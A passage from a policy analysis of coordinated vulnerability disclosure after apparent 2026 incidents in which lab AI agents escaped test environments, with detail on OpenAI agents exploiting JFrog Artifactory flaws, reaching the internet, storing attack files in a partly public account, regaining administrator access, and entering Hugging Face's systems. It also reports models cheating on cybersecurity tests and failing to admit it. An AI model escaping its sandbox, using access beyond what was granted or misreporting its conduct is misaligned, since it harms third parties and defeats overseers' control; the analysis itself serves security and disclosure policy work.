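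These cases influenced one another, so although they look like the beginning of a norm, their prompt disclosure may reflect the publicity of one summer more than a settled practice. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and XBOW wrote its post in response to the same news. AISI detected its incident independently but published it when the subject was already attracting wide attention. A better test would be an incident that a lab discovered by itself when the subject was getting less attention and no victim had noticed.

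The table also leaves out incidents that went undetected or undisclosed. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), two more security companies, Horizon3 and Armadin, described agents trying to leave their test environments. Horizon3's agent got past a badly configured firewall on a co-founder's home network and began scanning other systems. On 21 July, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that every model it tested had tried to cheat in at least some cybersecurity tests. The models often failed to admit it afterwards, so a lab that has not searched its records has little reason to assume it has nothing to report.

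The cases are even less help in deciding how quickly to tell a vendor about a flaw. Only the OpenAI case clearly involves both a lab's own model and a new flaw, and Google gave no dates for the zero-day it reported. The other cases therefore provide no benchmark for the ten days between the agents' first use of the June flaw in Artifactory and OpenAI's report to JFrog.

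## Reporting the flaw to the vendor, and how long it stays secret

Existing disclosure policies limit how long a vendor has to fix a flaw after receiving a report. They leave it to the lab how long it takes to notice what its model did, work out which product was at fault and write the report, so they would not settle whether OpenAI's ten days were too long. This takes more work than an ordinary report because the people writing it did not find the flaw and have to reconstruct it from the model's records.

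### From the model's records to the vendor

Before repairing anything, the lab should preserve the model's commands and written reasoning, the network logs and a copy of the attacked software as the model left it. Restoring the service first can easily wipe this evidence. OpenAI's staff had a rebuilt Artifactory running less than six hours after they opened the incident of 5 July, but they had kept the old installation's storage, which a hastier rebuild might have destroyed. OpenAI later dated the first file that its agents wrote there to 20 April, almost 11 weeks before the incident was opened.

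Anything the agents leave behind can also help the next model. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a key and some code that earlier agents had stored in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. The lab therefore has to keep the evidence where no model under test can reach it, and replace every password and key it contains.

Staff then reproduce the flaw on a separate copy of the software that has no route to the internet. The records may not show why a model got through, and the cause may not be a flaw in the product. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with Artifactory credentials that OpenAI had given them. Some agents reached the internet through OpenAI's own browsing service, and others exploited real flaws in Artifactory. JFrog could fix only those flaws. A lab that skips this step may report its own settings mistake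 to the vendor or, worse, dismiss a real flaw as a settings mistake. But if its model has already done damage, the lab should not wait for a perfect reproduction. OpenAI and JFrog reproduced the Artifactory flaws together.

Next, a person checks the finding. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every flaw an automated system finds, and a second engineer reviews every flaw an engineer finds. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher generally confirms each finding, and the report states that AI discovered it.

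Models sometimes report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings and confirmed 94.2 percent. Maintainers might have confirmed fewer, because the firms also counted real flaws that a maintainer would not consider worth fixing.

Human review is slow. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by then, and the firms had reviewed about one in six. When a lab's model has just broken into something, the break-in is good evidence that the flaw is real, so the lab has less reason to wait for review and the finding should not have to queue behind thousands of candidates.

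The report goes to the vendor's private security contact. OpenAI's reports typically explain the flaw's impact, list the affected versions and give steps for reproducing it. Anthropic also includes a draft patch when it has the source code and its tools produce one. The lab may know only that the version it ran is vulnerable, and the vendor then has to work out which others are.

OpenAI's list leaves out whether anyone has already exploited the flaw, which a vendor needs to know to decide how urgently to act. A proof of concept looks the same whether it comes from a research project or a break-in. The lab should say when its model first used the flaw, on whose systems, and whether the exploit may have left the lab.

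After sending the report, the lab has to keep searching the records for further flaws. OpenAI reported one on 6 July, and by 8 July its agents were getting out through another. On 26 June, agents had already posted instructions on the message board for reaching the internet through Artifactory, which others had been doing for a month. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July after the rebuild, a sign that agents were still looking for a way out. A careful search might not have identified the flaw they used next, but it would have shown that the reported flaw was not the only weakness.

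Finally, the lab helps the vendor test the fix, as OpenAI did with JFrog. A patch can close one route and leave a similar one open, so the test has to cover more than the original attack. The model that found the flaw is an obvious choice for finding a way round the patch, but running it again repeats the kind of test that went wrong and requires much stricter isolation. OpenAI reported that it had shut down its experimental model's family by 23 July, four days before JFrog announced the fix, so it may have checked the final patches without that model.

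The finder and the vendor may still disagree about whether the fix works. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor about this, and the question is hardest to answer when outsiders cannot inspect the code.

### When the duty to report begins

OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July, ten days after its agents first used the June flaw, nine days after the first alert and one day after staff understood that the agents had taken control of Artifactory. JFrog wrote that OpenAI had reported "responsibly and immediately", which is accurate only if the duty to report began on 5 July.

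A reporting deadline that starts when the model first uses the flaw may expire before anyone at the lab notices, which would make it impossible to meet. The argument for starting it then is that other customers are exposed from that day, and a lab couldn't postpone the deadline by not looking.

Counting the time from when a lab understands what happened is practical, but it rewards the lab for investigating slowly. OpenAI's responders let the test continue after the June alert, and under this rule the additional eight days don't count against the company.

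It makes more sense for the first alert to trigger a duty to investigate than a duty to report. Most alerts probably do not involve a new flaw, and a lab that had to write to a vendor after each one would have a reason to monitor its models less. A workable rule would require the lab to investigate promptly, report within about a day of understanding the flaw, and tell the vendor the date its model first used the flaw. By this standard, OpenAI reported quickly but investigated the June alert too slowly. Its handling of the May flaw looks worse, because OpenAI describes no investigation after a team noticed the forbidden internet access.

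Neither lab's policy contains such a rule. OpenAI's procedure begins when it discovers a flaw, and Anthropic aims to notify vendors as soon as possible, so a lab could discover a flaw months late and still comply with either policy.

Anthropic's dashboard partly lets outsiders check what a finder knew and when. It lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but that outsiders can later compare with the published details. If labs did the same for flaws their models exploited in tests, a fingerprint would prove that the lab knew of the flaw by the day the fingerprint appeared, but not that it hadn't known earlier. The dates on Anthropic's list come from the company's own records and may precede the fingerprints.

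### What the policies require

OpenAI first published its policy in June 2025. In OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company explained that such reports would become a necessary practice as AI systems improved. The version of September 2025 covers flaws that OpenAI discovers through its own use of other companies' software, so it clearly applied to Artifactory. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and does not commit to a publication date. It may publish if:

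- the vendor agrees;
- there is credible evidence of active exploitation;
- contacting the vendor seems futile, for example because it does not respond;
- the vendor seems unlikely to take appropriate action or has not been diligent;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also inform CISA or another coordinator without the vendor's consent. But it does not promise to publish in any of these situations, and it reserves the right to depart from the policy. This gives OpenAI wide discretion over whether publication is essential, and a conflict of interest when publication would embarrass it. In July, OpenAI had evidence of exploitation from the start and could have named Artifactory at once. Waiting for JFrog's fix was defensible, but the policy would have allowed OpenAI to wait much longer.

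For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. If a patch comes out sooner, it may publish then. Reports sent before that date keep the old 90-day limit. For flaws under active exploitation, the limit is seven days, whenever the report was sent.

A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or seven if attackers are exploiting the flaw. If a vendor does not respond within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator and will still publish on the original date. Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days, down from 45, before releasing the full technical details. It can make exceptions for unusually complex repairs and for problems that affect many projects.

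These deadlines might not apply to an accident like OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy covers open-source software, but it covers closed-source software only where the company is authorised to do security research. A licence to run a program does not necessarily permit looking for flaws in it. If a Claude model found a flaw in a commercial program by accident during an unrelated test, Anthropic could still follow the same timetable, but the vendor could not count on that. This issue did not arise in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because they involved no new flaw.

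A deadline also has little effect if the finder doesn't enforce it. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were past the 90-day limit with no details published. Another 168 would reach the limit within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone could check these figures against Anthropic's list.

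In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that these flaws had already gone unfixed past a 90-day limit, three times as long as the new one.

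Project Zero's new policy leaves less to negotiate. Since 13 November, the team has published each flaw 90 days after reporting it, and this period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. The team no longer offers a routine grace period. It will still tell a vendor if a fix doesn't work, but it won't change the publication date. It may publish earlier if attackers are exploiting the flaw, someone else has published it or the vendor asks. It rarely allows longer delays, but it did so for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and says it may do so again.

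Project Zero keeps the details of a flaw secret but makes public that it has reported one. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of sending a report. Anthropic, by contrast, withholds the name of the affected project until the disclosure period ends.

### One flaw under each policy

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw in an open-source program on 1 March 2027, before a patch exists. The table shows when each organisation would publish the details if it were the finder or, for CERT/CC, if it received the report that day.

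| Policy | No known exploitation | Attackers are exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No fixed date | No fixed date, but may publish at once |
| Anthropic | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension | 8 March, or 15 March with an extension |
| Project Zero | 30 April | 8 March |
| CERT/CC | 15 April | May publish earlier |

A patch changes when Anthropic publishes but not when Project Zero does. If the vendor releases a patch on 20 March, Anthropic can announce the flaw that day but will normally hold back the full technical details until 19 April, which gives customers 30 days to install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, Anthropic may publish the details on 31 March, even with no patch available. Project Zero publishes on 30 April in either case, so customers have 41 days to install a patch released on 20 March and one day to install one released on 29 April.

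Only Anthropic's deadline depends on the severity rating. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree on the rating, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's, so a maintainer who considers the flaw moderate can delay publication from 31 March to 15 April. Silvanovich rejects using severity to set deadlines because it measures how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a maintainer who cannot fix everything in a month still has to decide what to fix first, and Anthropic's two deadlines at least indicate which flaws are more dangerous.

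If the vendor stays silent, Anthropic would turn to an outside coordinator on 16 March, which would leave the coordinator only 15 days to reach the vendor before Anthropic published. CERT/CC's policy would normally allow 45 days from the day it received the report, until 30 April.

### When the only known attacker is the lab's own model

If the lab's own model is the only known attacker, it is unclear which column of the table applies. The choice of column would change the publication date by 23 days under Anthropic's policy and 53 days under Project Zero's. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines active exploitation in its policy. Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the version in force until November, reserved the seven-day limit for flaws that someone was exploiting "against real users".

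A model that attacks a disposable test copy of a program has not attacked a real user. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its Artifactory was a working service that many teams' models relied on, and the agents took it over without permission. But OpenAI has not reported that the agents attacked anyone else's copy of Artifactory, and they got into Hugging Face's systems by other means.

If no patch exists, a lab that has stopped its model and holds the only copy of the exploit has little reason to publish the flaw within seven days, because attackers would probably use what it published. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* that attacks on a later Artifactory flaw began within days of its publication.

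A lab can easily be wrong about holding the only copy of its attack files. The outside storage account that OpenAI's agents used in July held attack files, including some for Artifactory, and parts of the account were open to the public. OpenAI began removing the files after it discovered them, but someone else could have copied them first.

It would make sense to apply the seven-day limit whenever the exploit may have left the lab's control. That would normally include any attack on another organisation, since it may leave traces of the exploit on the victim's machines. If the exploit has stayed inside the lab, the vendor still needs to hear about the flaw immediately, but the ordinary deadline can apply.

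The lab may have to change the deadline as it learns more. On 6 July, OpenAI believed it had contained the problem, which supported an ordinary deadline. Two weeks later it found the outside storage account, which supported a much shorter deadline. For the flaw it reported on 6 July, a seven-day limit would have ended on 13 July and a 90-day limit on 4 October. JFrog's announcement came on 27 July, between those dates.

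### The dispute over shorter deadlines

Anthropic and Project Zero are shortening their deadlines mainly because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Anthropic argues that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days was reasonable when it could be expected to stay private for months, but its researchers now see more flaws that others have found independently. Models can also help write the fix. JFrog, itself a vendor, takes a similar view and calls a flaw left unfixed for weeks "a gift to attackers".

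Anthropic has not published how often others independently find the flaws it reports, so most of the public evidence is individual cases. According to Garrity, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Several other flaws on Anthropic's list had also been patched before Anthropic reported them. These cases probably understate how often flaws are rediscovered, because an attacker who found the same flaw would have told nobody.

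A flaw found by an unreleased model may stay secret for longer, because attackers may need months to catch up if the model is much better at hacking than anything the public can use. But the lab shouldn't rely on this for long. OpenAI also offered customers GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, though with safeguards that it had removed for the test.

The main argument for longer deadlines is that the people who fix flaws cannot keep up. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, but Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 flaws, 12 percent of those it had reported.

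That figure doesn't show that maintainers were too slow to fix the other 88 percent, because Anthropic had sent some of the reports only days earlier. It had also sent 3,225 without the outside firms' review, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of those may describe flaws that don't exist. Even so, maintainers had answered far more reports than they had resolved, and a shorter deadline does not increase the hours they can spend on fixes.

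The backlog at Anthropic is larger still. When Garrity looked at the dashboard, 1,596 of 23,019 candidates had reached maintainers, and at that pace reporting the rest would have taken about 2.4 years. By November the share reported had risen from 7 to 13 percent, but Anthropic's models had found new candidates faster than the company could report them, so the backlog had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900. Many of these may be false positives or duplicates. The rest are flaws that Anthropic's models have found and no vendor has heard about, and no disclosure deadline applies until Anthropic reports them.

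Project Zero's older figures suggest how a strict limit affects better-resourced vendors. Of 1,927 flaws Project Zero counted after introducing a 14-day grace period in 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. Without the grace period, the share published before a patch would have risen from 3 to 15 percent if vendors had worked at the same pace. Some would probably have worked faster, since people tend to use an extension when they have one. The figures do not show how many could have met a 30-day limit.

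Vendors gave Project Zero several reasons not to shorten the limit abruptly. Users would suffer if details came out while vendors were still improving their procedures. Developers might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more dangerous ones reported by people without a deadline. And a vendor with no hope of meeting the limit might stop trying. In response, Project Zero spread the change over more than a year, but a gradual change will protect users and keep vendors trying only if vendors become faster. Developers will still have an incentive to fix the flaws Project Zero reports first as long as other finders allow more time.

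Anthropic tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with them before it sends a large number of findings, but it exempts actively exploited flaws. The exemption is reasonable because maintainers' limited capacity is a much weaker argument for pacing when the report covers a single flaw that a lab's model has already used. The lab has a working exploit, knows how its model found the flaw and can assign engineers to help with the patch. The lab also caused the emergency, so it should do more of the work than a researcher who found the flaw harmlessly.

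### Whether AI-found flaws should be secret at all

Some open-source developers doubt that even a short disclosure deadline can keep a flaw secret. In April 2026, the maintainer Jeremy Stanley suggested on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, that secrecy might be pointless for flaws found with a language model because others could easily find them too. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption for Red Hat's version of Linux, replied that independent groups using language models were already reporting the same flaws during embargoes.

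Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, used this to argue against accepting embargoes on flaws found with publicly available models. Secrecy takes effort and can delay the patch, because fewer people can work on it and they have to hide what they are doing. If an attacker may already know about the flaw, Bachmeyer would rather fix it quickly in public. Alan Coopersmith, another participant, said that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to lean the same way.

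The company ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and heard of no duplicates. Bachmeyer suspected that the company's messages were AI-generated marketing, and a dozen reports are weak evidence against Lang's experience of handling duplicates. But the objection is still a good one, because attackers may not all know about a flaw that a second person could find, and publishing it reveals it to all of them at once.

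Bachmeyer's proposal makes most sense for open-source projects, where many people can help with the patch and users can install it soon after. It would have worked badly for JFrog. Outsiders could not have released a new version of Artifactory to its customers, so an immediate public report would have informed many attackers but few people who could fix the flaw. Bachmeyer's argument also depends on other people having access to the same tool, and much of OpenAI's activity involved an unreleased model.

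### OpenAI's plan for flaws in widely used software

In October, OpenAI proposed almost the opposite approach for critical flaws that affect many products. It would keep the flaw secret while gradually telling more of the organisations that have to prepare for it. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and develop a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways round the fix and for similar flaws.
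2. Selected organisations get an early warning. Distributors can adapt the fix to older versions, hosting companies can test temporary protections, and security companies can prepare filters that block attacks.
3. The people coordinating the response bring in governments.
4. When the fix and publication plan are firm, maintainers warn a wider group of distributors, service providers and operators.
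5. After the patch comes out, the coordinators publish guidance and help operators install it.

Whether an organisation gets details of the flaw depends on its role in protecting others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision, and each organisation receives only the details it needs. The group would reconsider the timetable if attackers began exploiting the flaw, details leaked or work on the fix stalled.

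The plan came out of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol in August. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's October post announcing the plan, says that the security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI then coordinated the response for two months with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare. The case shows the value of preparation, but also the risk of rediscovery, since two groups of defenders found the same critical flaw and an attacker might have found it too.

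Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process a model in some ways until it broke down as the patches were about to come out on 21 October. Companies rushed to install the patches, and many sites had gone offline as a precaution. Keeping a secret for two months among so many organisations is impressive, but it has to hold until operators can get the patch. Each new group that learns of the flaw could leak it, and OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

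If a lab's own model had exploited such a flaw, it would be important for maintainers to decide who hears first, because the lab would have a reason to limit who finds out. The exploitation might also leave the timetable open to change from the start. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long the secrecy should last and has not proposed a limit. The two months spent on PHP would exceed Anthropic's 2027 limit for a serious flaw, even with the 14-day extension, unless Anthropic used one of its exceptions for complex or widespread problems.

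## The vendor's fix and its warning to customers

A vendor that has confirmed a flaw should fix every version it still supports and explain how urgent the upgrade is. If customers host the software themselves, the vendor also has to reach the people who install the fix.

On 27 July 2026, JFrog announced that its cloud customers were already protected and that it had told self-hosted customers to upgrade. It published the CVE records the same day. Protecting the cloud first makes sense because outsiders can't download the software running on JFrog's servers to see what changed, as they can with a self-hosted version.

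### How many flaws there were

JFrog's security advisory lists 13 CVE records dated 27 July. JFrog rates eight of the flaws high, five medium and none critical. News reports put the number of flaws at eight or nine.

The reports' counts cover different sets of flaws. Paganini's *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists the nine that JFrog fixed in the versions it released that day. The software site ToolsLib (2026) repeats the news outlet BleepingComputer's count of eight, which includes only flaws credited to OpenAI. JFrog credits the ninth to a researcher at another company, Oligo Security, in the CVE Program's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026). The other four records describe flaws that JFrog had already fixed in earlier versions.

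JFrog issues the CVE numbers and sets the severity scores for flaws in its own products. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) republished the scores in a notice on 31 July.

| CVE record | What an attacker could do | Score | Fixed in | Fix available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65618 | Reach internal services | 6.5 | 7.133.6 | By 26 May |
| CVE-2026-42016 | Gain extra privileges | 8.1 | 7.133.11 | By 26 May |
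| CVE-2026-42017 | Obtain privileged credentials | 8.8 | 7.133.21, 7.146.8 | By 26 May |
| CVE-2026-65616 | Become an administrator | 8.8 | 7.146.27 | 15 July |
| CVE-2026-65617 | Run code on the server | 8.8 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-65921 | Write files outside the permitted folder | 8.8 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-66014 | Gain extra privileges | 8.8 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
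| CVE-2026-66015 | Become an administrator temporarily | 7.2 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-65922 | Alter restricted internal data | 7.1 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-65923 | Make the server send unintended requests | 6.8 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-65924 | Make the server send unintended requests | 6.5 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
| CVE-2026-65925 | Make the server send unintended requests | 6.5 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |
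| CVE-2026-66018 | Read secrets from other software builds | 6.5 | 7.146.34, 7.161.15 | 27 July |

JFrog's public release notes, *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, list 26 May as the release date of version 7.146.15. According to the advisory, that version was already free of the first three flaws, so JFrog had a fix at least two months before it published their records. Until then, customers on older versions had no specific reason to hurry to upgrade, but an attacker who compared the versions could have found the flaws.

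CVE-2026-65616 may be the flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July, which its agents had used to make themselves administrators. JFrog released the fix for CVE-2026-65616 nine days after that report, but JFrog does not match any of the 13 flaws to a particular report from OpenAI.

### Customers on older versions

JFrog maintains several branches of Artifactory, each a series of versions that gets its own repairs. Customers can therefore fix a flaw without taking on every new feature, which reduces the risk that an upgrade breaks something. Version 7.161.15 brought a new version of Java and dozens of other changes. For 7.146.34, released the same day, JFrog lists only the security fixes and a stricter rule that could block some outside downloads for Terraform, a tool for setting up servers. An operator already on the 7.146 branch could install 7.146.34 with much less testing.

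For seven of the nine flaws fixed on 27 July, JFrog's advisory lists a fixed version on each of six branches, from 7.111 to 7.161. The other two flaws affected only the 7.146 and 7.161 branches. These releases cover the nine flaws well, but some leave older flaws unfixed. According to JFrog's version ranges, a customer on the 7.125 branch who installed the recommended 7.125.18 still had all four older flaws, because JFrog had fixed them only on later branches. A customer who installed 7.133.27 still had one, CVE-2026-65616.

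According to the advisory, only 7.146.34 and 7.161.15 were free of all 13 flaws, and customers had to compare 13 entries to work that out. JFrog may have repaired the older branches without listing the repairs, but customers could not have known that. One sentence at the top of the advisory, telling everyone to move to one of those two versions, would have been more useful. By September, attackers were targeting CVE-2026-42016, one of the flaws with no listed fix in the older branches.

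### Why the scores understate the danger

CVSS normally rates each flaw by itself. All 13 scores assume that the attacker already has an account on the customer's Artifactory, which lowers them. Five of the flaws score 8.8. If no account were needed and everything else stayed the same, each would score 9.8, above the 9.0 threshold for a critical rating.

An attacker can sometimes use one flaw to get the access that another requires. Suppose one flaw, scored 6.5, gives a stranger the access of an ordinary user. A second, scored 8.8, turns an ordinary user into an administrator. Neither is critical, but together they let a stranger take over the server. A customer who installs critical fixes within a day and all others at the end of the month would leave both flaws open for weeks.

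JFrog warned in the release notes that several of the flaws, "when chained together, could result in a critical attack scenario" if the customer had switched on Anonymous Access, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production systems. JFrog did not repeat the warning in the advisory's entries for the 13 flaws. The same warning appears in the notes for the version of 15 July, but JFrog may have added it later, since those notes also include a CVE number that JFrog published only on 27 July.

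The Anonymous Access setting also affects individual scores. NVD's *CVE-2026-65924 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that someone without a login could exploit that flaw if the setting was on. The flaw's score of 6.5 is based on an attacker who has a login.

JFrog's warning may have reassured customers too much. Turning off Anonymous Access does not stop an employee, someone with a stolen password or an AI agent with its own login, and OpenAI had given its agents Artifactory credentials. Some customers were also less protected from strangers than they thought, because another flaw, CVE-2026-42018, let a stranger obtain anonymous access even with the setting off. NetSPI, the security company that found the flaw, reports that JFrog fixed it in version 7.146.8, released before the end of May. But on four older branches, the fix came in later versions than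 those JFrog recommended on 27 July, and JFrog did not publish its record of the flaw until 12 August.

Attackers may still exploit a flaw that is rated medium. JFrog gave that rating to CVE-2026-66384, another Artifactory flaw from its August advisories. CISA soon added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited and ordered federal agencies to fix it by 10 September, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*.

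### Whether anyone had used the flaws

CISA asks vendors to describe any exploitation and the traces it leaves in the advisory, but JFrog mentioned neither in its entries for the 13 flaws. JFrog explained in its blog post that OpenAI's models had used flaws in Artifactory to escape a test environment. An administrator who read only the advisory would have missed this, as would a company that uses software to sort CVE records by urgency.

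Government agencies gave conflicting accounts of whether the flaws had been exploited. In the CVE Program's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), JFrog credits an OpenAI engineer with finding CVE-2026-65921. CISA marked the record "Exploitation: none" within an hour of its publication, probably too soon to have considered OpenAI's test. Four days later, NCSC-NL wrote that an OpenAI model had exploited the flaws in its notice, which covers all 13, as zero-days. The agency rated the likelihood of further abuse medium and the possible damage high.

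NCSC-NL cited OpenAI's public statement as its source, but that statement was narrower than NCSC-NL's account. In the late-July passage that Paganini quotes, OpenAI wrote that its models had exploited one zero-day in Artifactory to reach the internet and had identified other flaws during a later review. OpenAI's August report showed that the agents had exploited several flaws. But at least one of them, CVE-2026-42016, was almost certainly not a zero-day at the time. The CVE Program's *Incorrect authorization validation of user token in JFrog Artifactory allows Privilege Escalation* (2026) shows that JFrog reserved the number on 23 April, and a fixed version was available by 26 May, the day the agents first reached the internet through an Artifactory flaw.

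JFrog could have prevented much of this confusion by stating which flaws an AI model had exploited in its developer's installation, when it did so, and whether JFrog knew of any other victims. Customers could then have checked their own records for the same period.

### Does a lab's test count as exploitation?

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue sets deadlines for US civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws it lists, and many private companies use it to decide what to patch first. CISA (2026) said in a June bulletin that it adds flaws "based on evidence of active exploitation". Taken literally, that wording could cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own Artifactory, but the takeover did not necessarily put a federal agency with a separate copy in more danger.

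The list is useful because it is selective. Labs' models find thousands of flaws, and if every successful attack inside a test counted, agencies would spend time on flaws that no criminal has used. CISA could count an attack only once the exploit may have left the lab's control, which is also when the seven-day disclosure limit should start to apply.

Customers deciding how fast to patch need less certainty than CISA does. A break-in by a model proves that the flaw is exploitable in practice, and the attack files in the agents' partly public storage account were another reason to hurry. Self-hosted customers would have been right to treat the July flaws as already exploited, regardless of their CVE records.

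### From a published fix to an installed one

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how well a freely downloadable model could exploit this gap in Firefox. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, puts security fixes into the browser's public source code before the new version reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the study.

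Epoch gave the model, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, the current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had a few simple tools and up to 48 hours. Epoch told it at the start to look for fixes that had not yet been released and then gave it no further help. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements, so GLM had to work out which changes concerned security.

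GLM had to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing per version. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 does not include preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and preliminary trials. The six successes are not fully independent, since three of the versions were minor updates to the other three. The public fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions. Those attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla and Mozilla repaired on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed, but Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe.

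Even with these limits, the result is bad news for customers who host their own software. Firefox's developers now release an update every week, and most copies install it automatically. But an Artifactory administrator may have to test a new version and schedule an interruption before installing it. If an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit, a customer who waits a month to upgrade is exposed for most of that month.

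Keeping source code secret protects software less than it used to. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not available, and the model produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the system. It also built eight exploits from 18 Firefox patches.

JFrog has responded by publishing less. Since mid-September, customers have had to log in to get many new versions and their detailed release notes. On 26 October, JFrog announced fixes for several high-severity flaws but withheld the CVE numbers to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. This makes attackers' work harder, though they may still get the software from a customer. It also gives customers less information to decide whether they can delay upgrading.

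Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, which is close to JFrog's new policy. They also advise vendors not to patch several flaws at once if attackers could combine them. JFrog patched several such flaws together on 27 July, but spreading the fixes over several releases would have left some flaws open for longer and required customers to upgrade repeatedly.

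### The attacks that followed

JFrog's customers had to upgrade repeatedly anyway. On 28 August, JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-82329, a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 that let a stranger become the administrator of an Artifactory server with default settings. JFrog released fixes for six branches and suggested a settings change to reduce the risk for customers who could not upgrade quickly. Its advisory for the July flaws had offered no such temporary measure.

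JFrog was less clear about which versions were affected. Its advisory gives 7.111.4 as the oldest, but in the CVE Program's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), JFrog also includes every earlier version. A customer on an earlier version might have read the advisory and concluded that there was nothing to do.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026), first issued on 1 September, cites public reports that attackers were exploiting the flaw. CISA added the flaw to its list on 2 September, five days after publication. On 11 September, CISA also added CVE-2026-42016, one of the 13 flaws from 27 July, and CVE-2026-42018, which NetSPI found. Wiz's *Loud, Fast, and Everywhere* describes attackers combining all three.

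This connects the September attacks with the flaws JFrog announced in July, but not with OpenAI's agents. JFrog does not say who found CVE-2026-82329 or mention any connection with OpenAI's tests. There is also no public evidence that the attackers used files from the agents' storage account. They could have learned enough to exploit CVE-2026-42016 from JFrog's fix and the published record, which had been available for more than six weeks when CISA listed the flaw.

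The publicity in July may have contributed indirectly by drawing attention to Artifactory. JFrog's advisory page lists 43 records published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one in the nearly two years before. Some of the increase may come from JFrog's own review of its code, and some from researchers and attackers who started looking for flaws after the news.

A customer who installed 7.161.15 on 27 July was protected from two of the three flaws used in the September attacks, but not from CVE-2026-82329, which alone was enough to take over a server. To keep up with the security fixes on that branch, the customer had to upgrade again on 12, 25 and 28 August.

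## Notifying the organisations attacked and the authorities

The lab has to warn everyone whose systems or accounts its model entered, even if the vendor has fixed the flaw, because a patch does not protect an organisation from an intruder who has already taken its passwords. The lab may also have to report to an authority, though few laws clearly covered what happened in July 2026.

### Whom to tell

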